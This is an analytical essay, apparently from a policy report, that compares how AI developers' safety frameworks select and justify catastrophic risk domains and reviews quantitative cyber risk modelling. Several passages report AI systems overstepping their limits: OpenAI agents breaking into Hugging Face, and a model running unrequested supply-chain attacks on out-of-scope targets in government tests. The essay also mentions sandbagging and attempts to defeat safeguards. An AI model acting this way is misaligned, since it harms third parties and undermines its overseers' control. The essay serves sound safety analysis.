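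In 2025 Meta said it might add, remove or update outcomes and scenarios as understanding improved (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*). It did so in April 2026, when it replaced its 2025 document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework adds loss of control but still sets out specific catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios for each domain. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta connects this addition to the greater autonomy that people now give to advanced models. It tested its Muse Spark model for loss of control before deployment and concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to pose that risk. Meta also promises reports that explain its decision to deploy each model, but explaining those decisions would not show why it added loss of control ahead of some other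 candidate.

The advantage of starting from outcomes is that every domain on the list is tied to a harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report, makes a similar point about thresholds, noting that testing whether a model lets an attacker complete a predefined scenario connects the model with the ultimate harm. Most developers still prefer capability thresholds for biology, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than training compute. The disadvantage of starting from outcomes is that somebody has to think of the outcome first. A company that starts from what its models can do is more likely to notice an ability that nobody expected, though it may also waste effort on abilities that lead to no great harm.

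### The industry's reasons for a short list

Four of OpenAI's five conditions closely match the four features that the Frontier Model Forum listed in June 2025 for risks that belong in a safety framework. The fifth, that a risk be "measurable", has no equivalent in the Forum's list, so a severe and credible risk with no good test could meet the Forum's criteria and still fail OpenAI's. The Forum also mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, while OpenAI requires hundreds of billions. The Forum's figure is close to the one in the UK government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

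The Forum defends short lists by comparing AI with nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It adds that governments in many countries already recognise the extreme risks that safety frameworks cover, whereas views of some other AI harms vary by culture. This shared recognition makes it easier for a company operating worldwide to apply one standard. But it has little to do with how much harm a risk would cause, and relying on it could favour familiar dangers over new ones.

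The Forum also says that sorting risks by severity and scale lets companies allocate resources in proportion to "potential likelihood and impact". Its four features could not do this, because they include no estimate of likelihood beyond requiring a credible pathway. The Forum explains that there are few past events to count, so estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative and any numbers tend to come from experts. It also warns developers against becoming too speculative. The agreement between OpenAI and the Forum is weak evidence that they are right, because OpenAI and Meta are both members and the Forum's report surveys its members' practices.

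### No order among the admitted domains

OpenAI admits a risk domain only if it meets all five yes-or-no conditions. These conditions don't rank the domains that pass, which include biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. If OpenAI had money for one more laboratory study or one more team of expert testers, it could not use the conditions to choose among the three. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the conditions as "clear criteria for prioritizing high-risk capabilities", but they only prioritize tracked domains over everything else.

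A domain must also meet all five of OpenAI's conditions, and strength on one can't make up for failing another. By contrast, when a company ranks risks by expected harm, enormous severity can make up for a low probability. Under OpenAI's conditions, a domain where the harm might kill a hundred million people fails if it has no adequate test, even though one where the harm might kill three thousand passes if it meets all five.

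OpenAI requires different safeguards for its tracked domains once a model becomes capable enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cybersecurity is the only domain whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. At the "High" level, self-improvement requires only stronger security. These differences follow from the nature of each threat. For example, a model that is good at hacking could break out of the systems that contain it, so the company needs protection against the model itself as well as its users. We therefore can't infer from these differences which domain OpenAI considers most dangerous.

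There are two small exceptions, both based on severity. In a footnote, OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones. It also prioritizes research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones. In both cases OpenAI compares named risks and gives a reason, so an outsider can dispute the comparison.

They are still incomplete, because OpenAI gives no figures and does not mention probability. If chemical attacks are much more likely than biological ones, they could do more harm on average, as happened with the invented scenarios A and C for some values of A's probability. OpenAI also uses biological results as indicators for chemistry, so it might see the danger late if a model were unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology. OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since OpenAI uses the test results to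 decide when the stronger safeguards start.

### Grave risks that nobody can measure

One objection to the "measurable" condition is that a risk can be grave even if no good test for it exists. Whether a good test exists depends on the state of the science, and sometimes on how much a company has spent on developing one. A company could leave out a grave risk because it had never paid anyone to design a test, and its framework would then give it no particular reason to fund one.

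OpenAI addresses risks of this kind through its Research Categories, and it commits to working on the missing threat models and tests. A practical argument for the condition is that a capability threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Putting unmeasurable risks on the main list could also mislead the public into thinking someone is monitoring them.

The reply is partly right, but a Research Category is a much weaker commitment than a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets no High or Critical threshold for Research Categories, so a model's growing ability in one does not by itself delay a release the way crossing a tracked threshold does. Research Categories also help only with risks that someone has already named. Without a deadline, a domain could stay in one for years while models improve.

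A company without a good test could still act by assuming the worst. OpenAI already plans to do this for sandbagging. If it can't get a model to show its true ability, it may use a conservative upper bound instead. Similarly, several developers added biological safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out a danger. A company could apply the same rule to a domain it can't measure by treating its most capable models as if they had crossed the threshold until a test exists. This would be expensive, and for some risks nobody would know which safeguards to apply. Safeguards are clearly possible for nuclear weapons, at least in part, because OpenAI already trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and checks how well they do so.

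### The 2021 baseline

What counts as "net new" depends on what the company compares its model with, and the argument for using the tools of a fixed year is strong. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of making a working weapon with the tools of 2021, and each year's models add one percentage point. By 2026 the chance is 6%, but no model looks alarming when compared with the previous year's. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". A company that always compares with 2021 counts the whole increase, so it cannot drop a domain merely because last year's models already gave the same help.

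Someone worried about ordinary crime could object that the condition neglects harms that were already common in 2021, such as extortion by hackers, even if AI makes them far more frequent. OpenAI's definition largely avoids this problem, because an attack at a new scale or a much lower cost also counts as a new outcome. A developer could object that a fixed baseline becomes unrealistic if anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same dangerous help, since one company's restraint may then prevent very little. The Forum notes that fixed baselines could hold a company back while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

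OpenAI deals with the second problem later, when it sets safeguards. A rival's release does not remove a domain from its list, but it can lead the company to relax the safeguards it requires there. OpenAI says it would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that relaxing its own rules did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. This division is sensible because competitors' behaviour affects what one company's safeguards can achieve, but it does not make the danger to the public any smaller.

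### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. The company had announced changes to its safety practices on 18 August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which mostly dates back to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

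The announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is mainly about monitoring, alignment and security while models are in training. OpenAI wants a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and it intends to involve outside organisations. The announcement gives no date for a new version of the framework and does not mention the five conditions. It is also unclear what has happened to the staff behind the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI disputes this.

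OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public release, in which the Safety Advisory Group still takes part. On 30 November the company proposed shared safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI had apparently not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 conditions remain current.

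The new practices have already made the distinction between the two kinds of category less clear. Undermining safeguards is officially only a Research Category, but OpenAI now monitors for it continuously during some of its most important work, which is more than the framework requires for several of the risks it tracks. According to the August announcement, the monitoring systems look for attempts to defeat safeguards, and staff may have to halt a training run within 30 minutes if they can't rule out a serious violation.

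## Justification by research and expert judgement: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they relied on research and expert advice to decide which risks to put first. Readers need to see the research to check this, whereas anyone can apply OpenAI's five conditions to a risk domain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, covers the domains where the company has determined, "based on early research", that significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise from future models". These are CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment. Unlike OpenAI's conditions, this criterion considers how probable risks are in a domain relative to other domains.

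### Google DeepMind's early research

Google DeepMind has barely changed this claim in two years, but it has changed the list of domains the claim covers. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, cited "initial research" and listed autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) made the claim in nearly its present words. By then the company had dropped autonomy, broadened biosecurity to CBRN and added manipulation. Misalignment was still exploratory and outside the four domains that the claim covered. In April 2026 the company merged misalignment with machine-learning research, which brought it under the claim.

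A list ought to change as research advances, but neither the first version nor the current one cites a study for the claim, so a reader can't tell which finding changed which domain. The table lists what someone would need to derive these four domains from "early research".

| What the inference needs | What version 3.1 supplies |
|---|---|
| The research | A mention of internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research, with no titles |
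| The candidates, including those that lost | "A wide range of risks"; only the chosen domains have names |
| Harm scenarios for each candidate | A statement that specific scenarios exist for the four chosen domains, and the capability levels based on them |
| How severe each scenario is | Two grades, "significant" and "severe", with no figures |
| How likely each scenario is | The words "may be most likely", with no estimate or period |
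| The comparison | Nothing |

The most important omission is which other domains, if any, the company considered. It could have written the same sentence after studying ten domains and keeping the four where severe harm looked most likely, or after starting with these four and stopping once it had found a frightening scenario in each. "Most likely" would mean much only in the first case.

The grades of severity are also hard to use. Google DeepMind sets its misuse thresholds at the point where a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Applying this definition properly would require estimating both probability and severity. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes much of the update but complains that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe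 harm begins, and says it could better justify its choice of capability levels.

### Reasons elsewhere in the framework

Google DeepMind does compare its domains in one place, where it recommends how well the industry should protect model weights against theft. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels mean protection against stronger attackers, and it gives reasons:

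- CBRN gets level 2+. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but the people whom a model would help most are unlikely to be good at stealing one.
- Cyber also gets 2+. States might want such a model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage.
- Harmful manipulation gets 2+ as well, because the harm would arrive more slowly and society has workable defences.
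- AI research gets level 3 once models have substantially accelerated progress, and level 4 once they can fully automate the work of any of Google's teams that improve AI. A thief with enough computing power could then quickly reach abilities well beyond those in the other domains.

These are the right kind of reasons because they concern who the attackers are, what defenders can do and how fast the harm would come, and an outsider can dispute them. For instance, a cybersecurity specialist might think the company is too hopeful about automated defence. But the levels rank the domains by how much theft of a model's weights would matter, not by overall risk, and they also take into account how much security would hinder innovation. Manipulation through a company's ordinary product could be a large risk even if nobody stole the weights.

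The 2024 version gave a rationale for each capability level. For biological misuse, the rationale was that amateurs mostly lack the knowledge to obtain and misuse biological agents, and a model could provide it. For cyberattacks, it was that automating simple attacks would make them cheaper and let attackers run them at scale. These rationales explain how a model could add to the danger, but not how many people would attempt such attacks.

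Google DeepMind uses evidence on that question later in the process. When a model has crossed a misuse threshold and the company is deciding whether to release it, staff may consider how often related events have happened, how severe they were, and whether data suggest that many people will attempt misuse. The company could publish the same kind of evidence when it chooses its domains.

### SaferAI's criticism and the case for the developer

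Stelling and colleagues criticise developers for tending to start from predefined risk categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. They also argue that a company that never states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders have trouble examining this implicit tolerance. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes four domains has implicitly judged everything else less urgent, and critics have no stated judgement to test.

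In Google DeepMind's defence, it is open about how little anyone knows. It admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it calls severe-risk research on manipulation "nascent". In 2024 it said it still needed to make its risk modelling more precise. The label "early research" may be accurate, and invented probabilities would be worse. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also note that they assessed whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and that what companies do may differ from what they have committed to in writing. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind was already running chemical, radiological and nuclear evaluations that its framework did not yet require.

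Some of the research is also public. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its framework, it said the framework built on its research on evaluating critical capabilities in frontier models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the later manipulation threshold builds on research into how generative AI manipulates people. If this is the "early research", it mostly concerns what models can do.

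One paper from the company, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), does compare scenarios. Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, reduced these to seven typical attack chains, and looked for the steps where AI would cut an attacker's costs most. This is much better evidence than a test score because it starts with what attackers actually do. The company can use it to decide which cyberattacks to test for first, but not to justify putting cyber ahead of manipulation. The paper also came out ten months after the company had put cyber on its list.

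Google DeepMind has probably chosen sensible domains, and it has reasons for them, but it hasn't supported the word "most". It could do so by naming the domains it considered and rejected, with a paragraph on each, which wouldn't help attackers.

### Anthropic's sources and its "compelling case"

Anthropic went further in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025. The policy says that the company set its priorities by drawing on published and commissioned research, specialists in each field, expert forecasters, other members of the Frontier Model Forum and debate among its own staff. Forecasters usually give probabilities, so Anthropic may well have had numbers for some of these risks, but the policy names only the kinds of source and not what any of them concluded.

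Anthropic's policy sorted risks into tiers. It set capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and Anthropic said these thresholds reflected its understanding of "the most pressing catastrophic risks". It placed cyber operations on a second list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, as a capability not yet understood well enough to include.

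Anthropic gave reasons for the difference between the first two tiers. Help for people with basic technical training could greatly increase the number of actors able to use CBRN weapons, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. Capabilities on the second list, such as cyber, might also help defenders, so stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary. This supports putting biology ahead of cyber, but Anthropic also placed cyber in the second tier because it did not yet know where to set a threshold. The policy therefore does not separate smaller risks from risks that the company understands less.

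In version 2.2, Anthropic also made the most demanding promise about likelihood in any of these documents, which was to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. The promise covered both severity and probability, and it put the burden of argument on the company. But it applied to testing models against thresholds that Anthropic had already set. A thorough map of the ways to misuse a model for biological weapons would help staff design good biology tests, but it would not show that biological risks should be monitored before cyber risks.

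### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, saying it wanted, among other things, to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.4, in force since July, the company says it wants to keep the policy focused on its central measures for "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risks as those with the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This definition sets a higher standard of severity than OpenAI's thousands of casualties and doesn't mention probability.

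The current thresholds cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic now describes some scenarios quite precisely. For novel weapons, it considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model would have to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps only hundreds of people in the world share. Anthropic compares the team's chances with those it would have using the best AI models of 2023, and the harm would have to be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. This scenario specifies an actor, a baseline and a severity, but to calculate a probability, someone would also need a time period and an estimate of how many such teams exist and want to build such a weapon.

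Anthropic explains particularly well why its evaluations of automated research focus on AI research alone for now. The threshold itself covers several fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. The company says that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, that it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields, and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. These reasons concern likelihood, ease of testing and severity, and a critic can dispute each separately. For example, a critic could agree that weapons research is harder to test but still consider it more dangerous. Outsiders would know much more about why Anthropic's thresholds cover biology and not cyber if the company explained that choice in the same way.

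Anthropic may give fuller reasoning in its Risk Reports, which version 3 introduced. It promises to explain in them how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together and to assess the overall level of risk. It will publish the reports with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review them. The reports could let readers compare the risks that Anthropic already covers, but they would help readers judge its choice of domains only if Anthropic also assessed some risks that it had decided to leave out.

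Anthropic's policy recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety once a model crosses a threshold, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. No developer has to make such an argument for a risk that has no threshold.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon justify their lists more briefly. Microsoft tracks capabilities that it believes could emerge in the short to medium term and could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It says that internal and external experts advised on the list. The time horizon is a crude measure of probability, but it gives a reason to put a danger that might arrive in two years ahead of one that might arrive in twenty. METR quotes Microsoft as defending its choice of qualitative thresholds on the grounds that risk assessment for frontier AI is still developing.

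According to METR, Amazon's thresholds describe capabilities within specified domains that "could cause severe public safety risks". The risks must be severe, but the word "could" allows them to be very unlikely.

### From capability to probability

All four companies rely heavily on evidence about what models can do, but evidence that models are getting good at something does not by itself show that harm is likely. For a harm that involves a human attacker, the expected number of successful attacks in a year can be roughly modelled as the product of four factors: the number of attempts, the share of attackers who get a model's help, the chance that an attacker with that help can carry out the attack, and the chance that defences fail to stop it. A capability test provides evidence about the third factor.

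The figures below are invented to show how much the others matter.

| | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.2 | 100 |
| Attackers who get the model's help | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a helped attacker can carry it out | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that defences fail | 50% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.005 | 0.1 |

An attacker with the model's help is five times as likely to be able to carry out the biological attack, but successful cyberattacks are 20 times as frequent because many more people try. Biology would still have the higher expected harm if one biological attack killed more than 20 times as many people as one cyberattack. Doubling the model's usefulness doubles a domain's total, but a company needs all four rows to compare two domains.

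The factors also affect each other. A more capable model may tempt people to attempt attacks they would otherwise never have tried. Defenders can use it too, which is why Anthropic treated cyber differently from CBRN weapons. No single company controls access, and Anthropic points out that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An attacker refused by one model can switch to an equally capable one with weaker protections.

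### The biology trial

Biology, unlike most domains, has a randomised trial. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported results from 153 novices who attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet. The sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group without, which correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

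This trial is better evidence than a biology quiz because it measures whether people can do the work. It counts against the idea that mid-2025 models had turned ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not show that the models were useless. So few people finished in either group that a rough 95% interval for the effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would more often than not have missed it.

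The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer. It also didn't include experts, so it doesn't address Anthropic's scenario of a well-funded team. The participants were volunteers in a study, and even a perfect estimate of their success would fill in only the third row of the table above, for only part of the work an attack would require.

The trial suggests that models may have given novices less help than developers feared when they added biological safeguards in 2025. The developers had to decide without this result, and the possible harm was enormous, so the trial doesn't make the precaution a mistake. But it should lower estimates of how much those models added to the risk from novices. A company that still ranks biology first would have a stronger case if it cited severity, weak defences and newer models rather than claiming that chatbots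 have already made novices dangerous.

### The cyber evidence

The evidence of cyber capability has become very strong. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level for the first time. Later that month *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 29.2% of runs of a full simulation, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

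The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The results are therefore suitable for choosing a domain to monitor, which depends on unmitigated risk, but not for predicting what members of the public will do with the released model.

The attempts in the table come from people, but here the model made the attempt itself, so the institute measured its propensity, or tendency to act in a certain way, as well as its skill. In loss-of-control scenarios, this propensity takes the place of human intent. A company can measure it in its own laboratory, but it can't measure terrorists' intentions there. However, models may behave differently in a simulation, and simulated targets reveal little about how quickly real defenders would notice an attempt.

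Real incidents fill some of these gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they got past a real company's defences, so analysts did not have to guess at each factor separately. One break-in that killed nobody is weak evidence about attacks that would kill thousands. Still, analysts can correct their estimates of common cyberattacks from experience, while the number of attempted biological attacks will remain mostly a matter of expert judgement, however good laboratory trials become. A developer that ranks biology first therefore has a greater need to publish that judgement, because outsiders have few events to check it against.

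## Scoring risks and publishing the scores

NVIDIA and Cohere come closer to publishing a ranking of risks than the other developers with safety frameworks. NVIDIA has a formula for scoring hazards numerically, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of four named harms.

### NVIDIA's formula

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) sets out NVIDIA's method. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but it says the process it uses for its other AI products would cover them too. The company first scores a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores becomes the model's overall rating. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Because the rating applies to the whole model, it does not show which of the model's risks is worst.

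In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard separately:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood is a single rating, while severity and observability are each the sum of two ratings.

| Factor | Rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1; low 2; medium 3; high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5; intermittent 1; permanent 2 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5; rapid 1; instantaneous 2 |
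| Observability | Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5; hard to detect 1; latent fault 2 |
| Observability | Predictability | Localized 0.5; uniform 1; random 2 |

Each factor has a maximum of 4, so scores run from 1 to 64. "Observability" is a confusing name, because a higher number means the hazard is harder to observe.

Two invented hazards show how observability can change a ranking. In the first, an attacker uses a model to wreck a city's water pumps. The likelihood is medium (3), the damage is permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and the attack is obvious and confined to one place (0.5 + 0.5), so it scores 3 × 4 × 1 = 12. In the second, a coding assistant occasionally puts a security flaw into customers' software. The likelihood is low (2), the harm is intermittent and rapid (1 + 1), and the flaws are latent and random (2 + 2), so it scores 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The coding flaw ranks higher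 even though it is less likely and half as severe on NVIDIA's scales. Without observability, the pump attack would score 12 and the coding flaw 4.

There is a case for scoring risks higher when they are hard to notice, because a hidden fault keeps doing damage until somebody finds it, and monitoring helps most where people would otherwise notice nothing. But NVIDIA's formula can't rank catastrophic risks, because its severity factor leaves out the size of the harm. An attack that kills ten people and one that kills ten million both get the maximum severity if they take effect immediately and can't be undone. NVIDIA also doesn't say what probability counts as "high" on its likelihood scale.

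NVIDIA says it identified its four risk domains through its own risk analysis and confirmed them from the literature, so it may well have scores for them, but the document doesn't include any. The only scores in the document are in a template, for a model that can spread disinformation. The risk starts at 49 and falls to 5 once engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and watermark its output.

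NVIDIA's scales cannot produce a score of 49, because the highest possible score is 64 and the next highest is 48. The 49 is probably a placeholder and the mistake doesn't matter, but readers can catch it only because NVIDIA published the scales.

Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of a single risk gives little insight, and that comparing risk levels across models and types of risk is far more valuable. That is a good reason to publish the four scores side by side.

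### Cohere's ratings

Cohere sells language models to businesses. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) rates four harms, each in a particular business setting.

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company that holds private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
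| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere gives a brief reason for each rating, which makes its table easier to challenge than most of what developers publish. Some of the reasons are weak. For example, Cohere rates the likelihood of discrimination as "high" because there is a large body of research on it, but the amount of research doesn't show how often the harm happens. The two "low" ratings assume that employers control what staff do with company tools. An estimate of unmitigated risk can fairly include those controls because they belong to customers rather than to Cohere, but the ratings hold only where the controls exist. Cohere accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

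Cohere calls the table illustrative and doesn't combine the two columns or rank the harms, so a reader can't tell whether discrimination, with two "high" ratings, comes before child abuse material, with a "low" and a "very high". The table also contains no mass-casualty scenarios, because Cohere sets such risks aside for reasons it explains elsewhere in the framework.

### Putting numbers on a risk model

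SaferAI has published the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risks in numbers. The first, a pilot called *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered a single step. The researchers invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI to estimate how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully if it had an AI model that could solve hacking puzzles up to a given difficulty. The baseline without AI was 25%, and the estimates suggested that the models of the time might provide an uplift of 5–10%.

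A whole risk model needs such a number for every step. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They combined types of attacker, target and method, favouring combinations that were historically common. They removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a difference. The final nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and the sabotage of infrastructure. Because these selection rules are public, anyone can dispute them. For instance, a preference for historically common attacks could exclude a new kind that only AI makes possible.

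Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Their product is the expected loss per year in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics from the American nonprofit MITRE. An attacker has to complete every step, so the team estimated each step's chance of success assuming the step before it had worked, then multiplied the chances together.

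As an example with invented figures, a hundred gangs each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 25% of the time, so 5% of attacks succeed. The 50 successful attacks a year cause losses of $200,000 each, so the baseline loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the steps' success rates to 60%, 50% and 30%, then 9% of attacks succeed and the annual loss rises to $18 million. That is an 80% increase in risk, though no step's success rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

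SaferAI set the real baselines using threat reports, case studies and expert review, mostly with data from before attackers used AI widely. To estimate AI's effect, it tied the factors to two public benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts estimated, for example, how many gangs would attempt an attack if they had an AI model that could solve a certain puzzle and all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had full use of the model's dangerous abilities, so the results are estimates of unmitigated risk.

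*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. SaferAI asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between those two values. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, and even that required 50 estimates from each person in each round. They discussed their differences in a workshop between the two rounds.

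For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step estimates the total loss and its uncertainty. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible losses instead of one figure. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect heavy damage, and mixing experts would hide that link.

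### What the cyber models found

With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from amateur phishing rose the most, because the simulated experts thought that AI already helped attackers research victims and write personal emails. Losses were significantly higher still for a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios.

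The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The rest of the drop seems to come from a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

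The estimates varied very widely. In the one scenario with both human and simulated experts, the humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed most with each other about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. A few very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution.

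The experts also did not always judge their own uncertainty well. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between how far an expert's estimates were from the others' and how wide the expert's ranges were. It was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One participant gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

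The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The numbers are also out of date. The best model in these estimates solved 55% of Cybench tasks, so the results for "current" AI are of little use for assessing a system like Astra.

Breaking the question into parts may be a mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guesses that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the model and asked them directly about the outcome, particularly when they know more about the model than its benchmark scores. Errors compound in a long chain, so if an analyst multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the total is about six times too high. But two experts who each give only a total can't find out where they disagree, and finding those disagreements is one of SaferAI's main reasons for publishing detailed numbers. A developer could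 ask both kinds of question and publish both answers.

Developers can't use these models to choose between cyber and biological risks, because the models cover only cyberattacks and count only economic harm. A biological version would be harder to build because there are so few past attacks to learn from. For building one, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends panels that include weapons experts and people who work in biodefence as well as biosecurity specialists, and it stresses training in calibration.

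### A survey that ranks 24 risks

A quicker method is to ask a large number of experts about every risk at once. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks on a scale of severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and gave the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These are the top five by severity if governments and companies take no further measures:

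| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

All five are within 0.05 points of each other, so they are effectively tied. When ranked by chance of catastrophe, competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth, but the intervals for all five overlap, so that order is uncertain too. The rankings also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, so some differences between risks may reflect differences between groups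 of experts.

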